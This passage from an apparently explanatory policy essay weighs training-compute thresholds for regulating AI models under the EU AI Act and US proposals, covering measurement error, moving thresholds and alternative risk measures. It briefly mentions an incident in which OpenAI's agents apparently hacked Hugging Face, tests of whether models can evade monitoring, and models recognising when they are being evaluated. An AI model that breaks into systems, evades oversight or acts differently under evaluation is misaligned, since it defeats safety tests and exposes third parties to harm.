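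This weakness matters most when a developer never notifies the Commission. A notification gives the Commission a calculation to examine. But if a developer concludes that its model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the Commission may have no reason to ask for the calculation, and an outside estimate would rarely be accurate enough to justify an accusation.

### Arguments for and against compute thresholds

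The strongest practical reason to use compute is that developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can usually tell before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. A regulator who relied on testing the finished model would have to wait until training ended. The European Commission points out that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present.

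*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds reasons based on hardware. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and equipment, and governments can restrict access to advanced chips much more easily than access to algorithms or datasets.

Measurement error matters little if the threshold only selects models for closer examination. Training compute varies by many orders of magnitude, and most models are far enough from the threshold that an error of 30% wouldn't move them across it. A developer whose model is wrongly included can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that was wrongly left out. Errors would be more serious if crossing the threshold automatically led to a fine or a ban.

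Critics mostly object that compute is a poor measure of risk, a problem that better accounting can't fix. Ansari cites Hooker's argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and doesn't always run in the same direction. McCandlish attributes many recent capability gains to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't get much bigger. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. This was apparently the hack by OpenAI's agents that Uuk mentions.

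Anthropic has a commercial interest in where the compute threshold is set. It believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover fewer of its models than of theirs. McCandlish says the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation look less self-serving. But outsiders can't check the efficiency claim because the companies keep their training compute secret.

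A fixed threshold also goes out of date, and people disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, 20 months after a threshold is set at the largest model's compute, the largest model would use ten times as much. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months.

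Anthropic argues for lowering the US threshold because of the opposite trend. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to train a model with a given dangerous ability, so a threshold meant to catch such models has to fall.

Both arguments can be right because they concern thresholds meant to cover different models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. A threshold for the leading models should rise as their developers use more compute, but a threshold for models that could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack should fall as such models take less compute to train, even if it then covers companies far behind the leaders.

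The 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds differ by a factor of ten, while a developer with good records can estimate its compute to within about 30%. The error in developers' own reports is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty about where to set the threshold. Outside estimates are less accurate, and some are off by a factor of ten.

Some of the critics would keep compute as one measure among several. Ansari considers thresholds useful for a first selection but insufficient on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an industry-wide limit on pre-training loss, which is also a single number. In response, IT之家 reports, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan said he would instead combine benchmarks of finished models with tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures also have errors.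 Kaplan notes, for example, that models' growing awareness of being evaluated complicates the results of safety tests.
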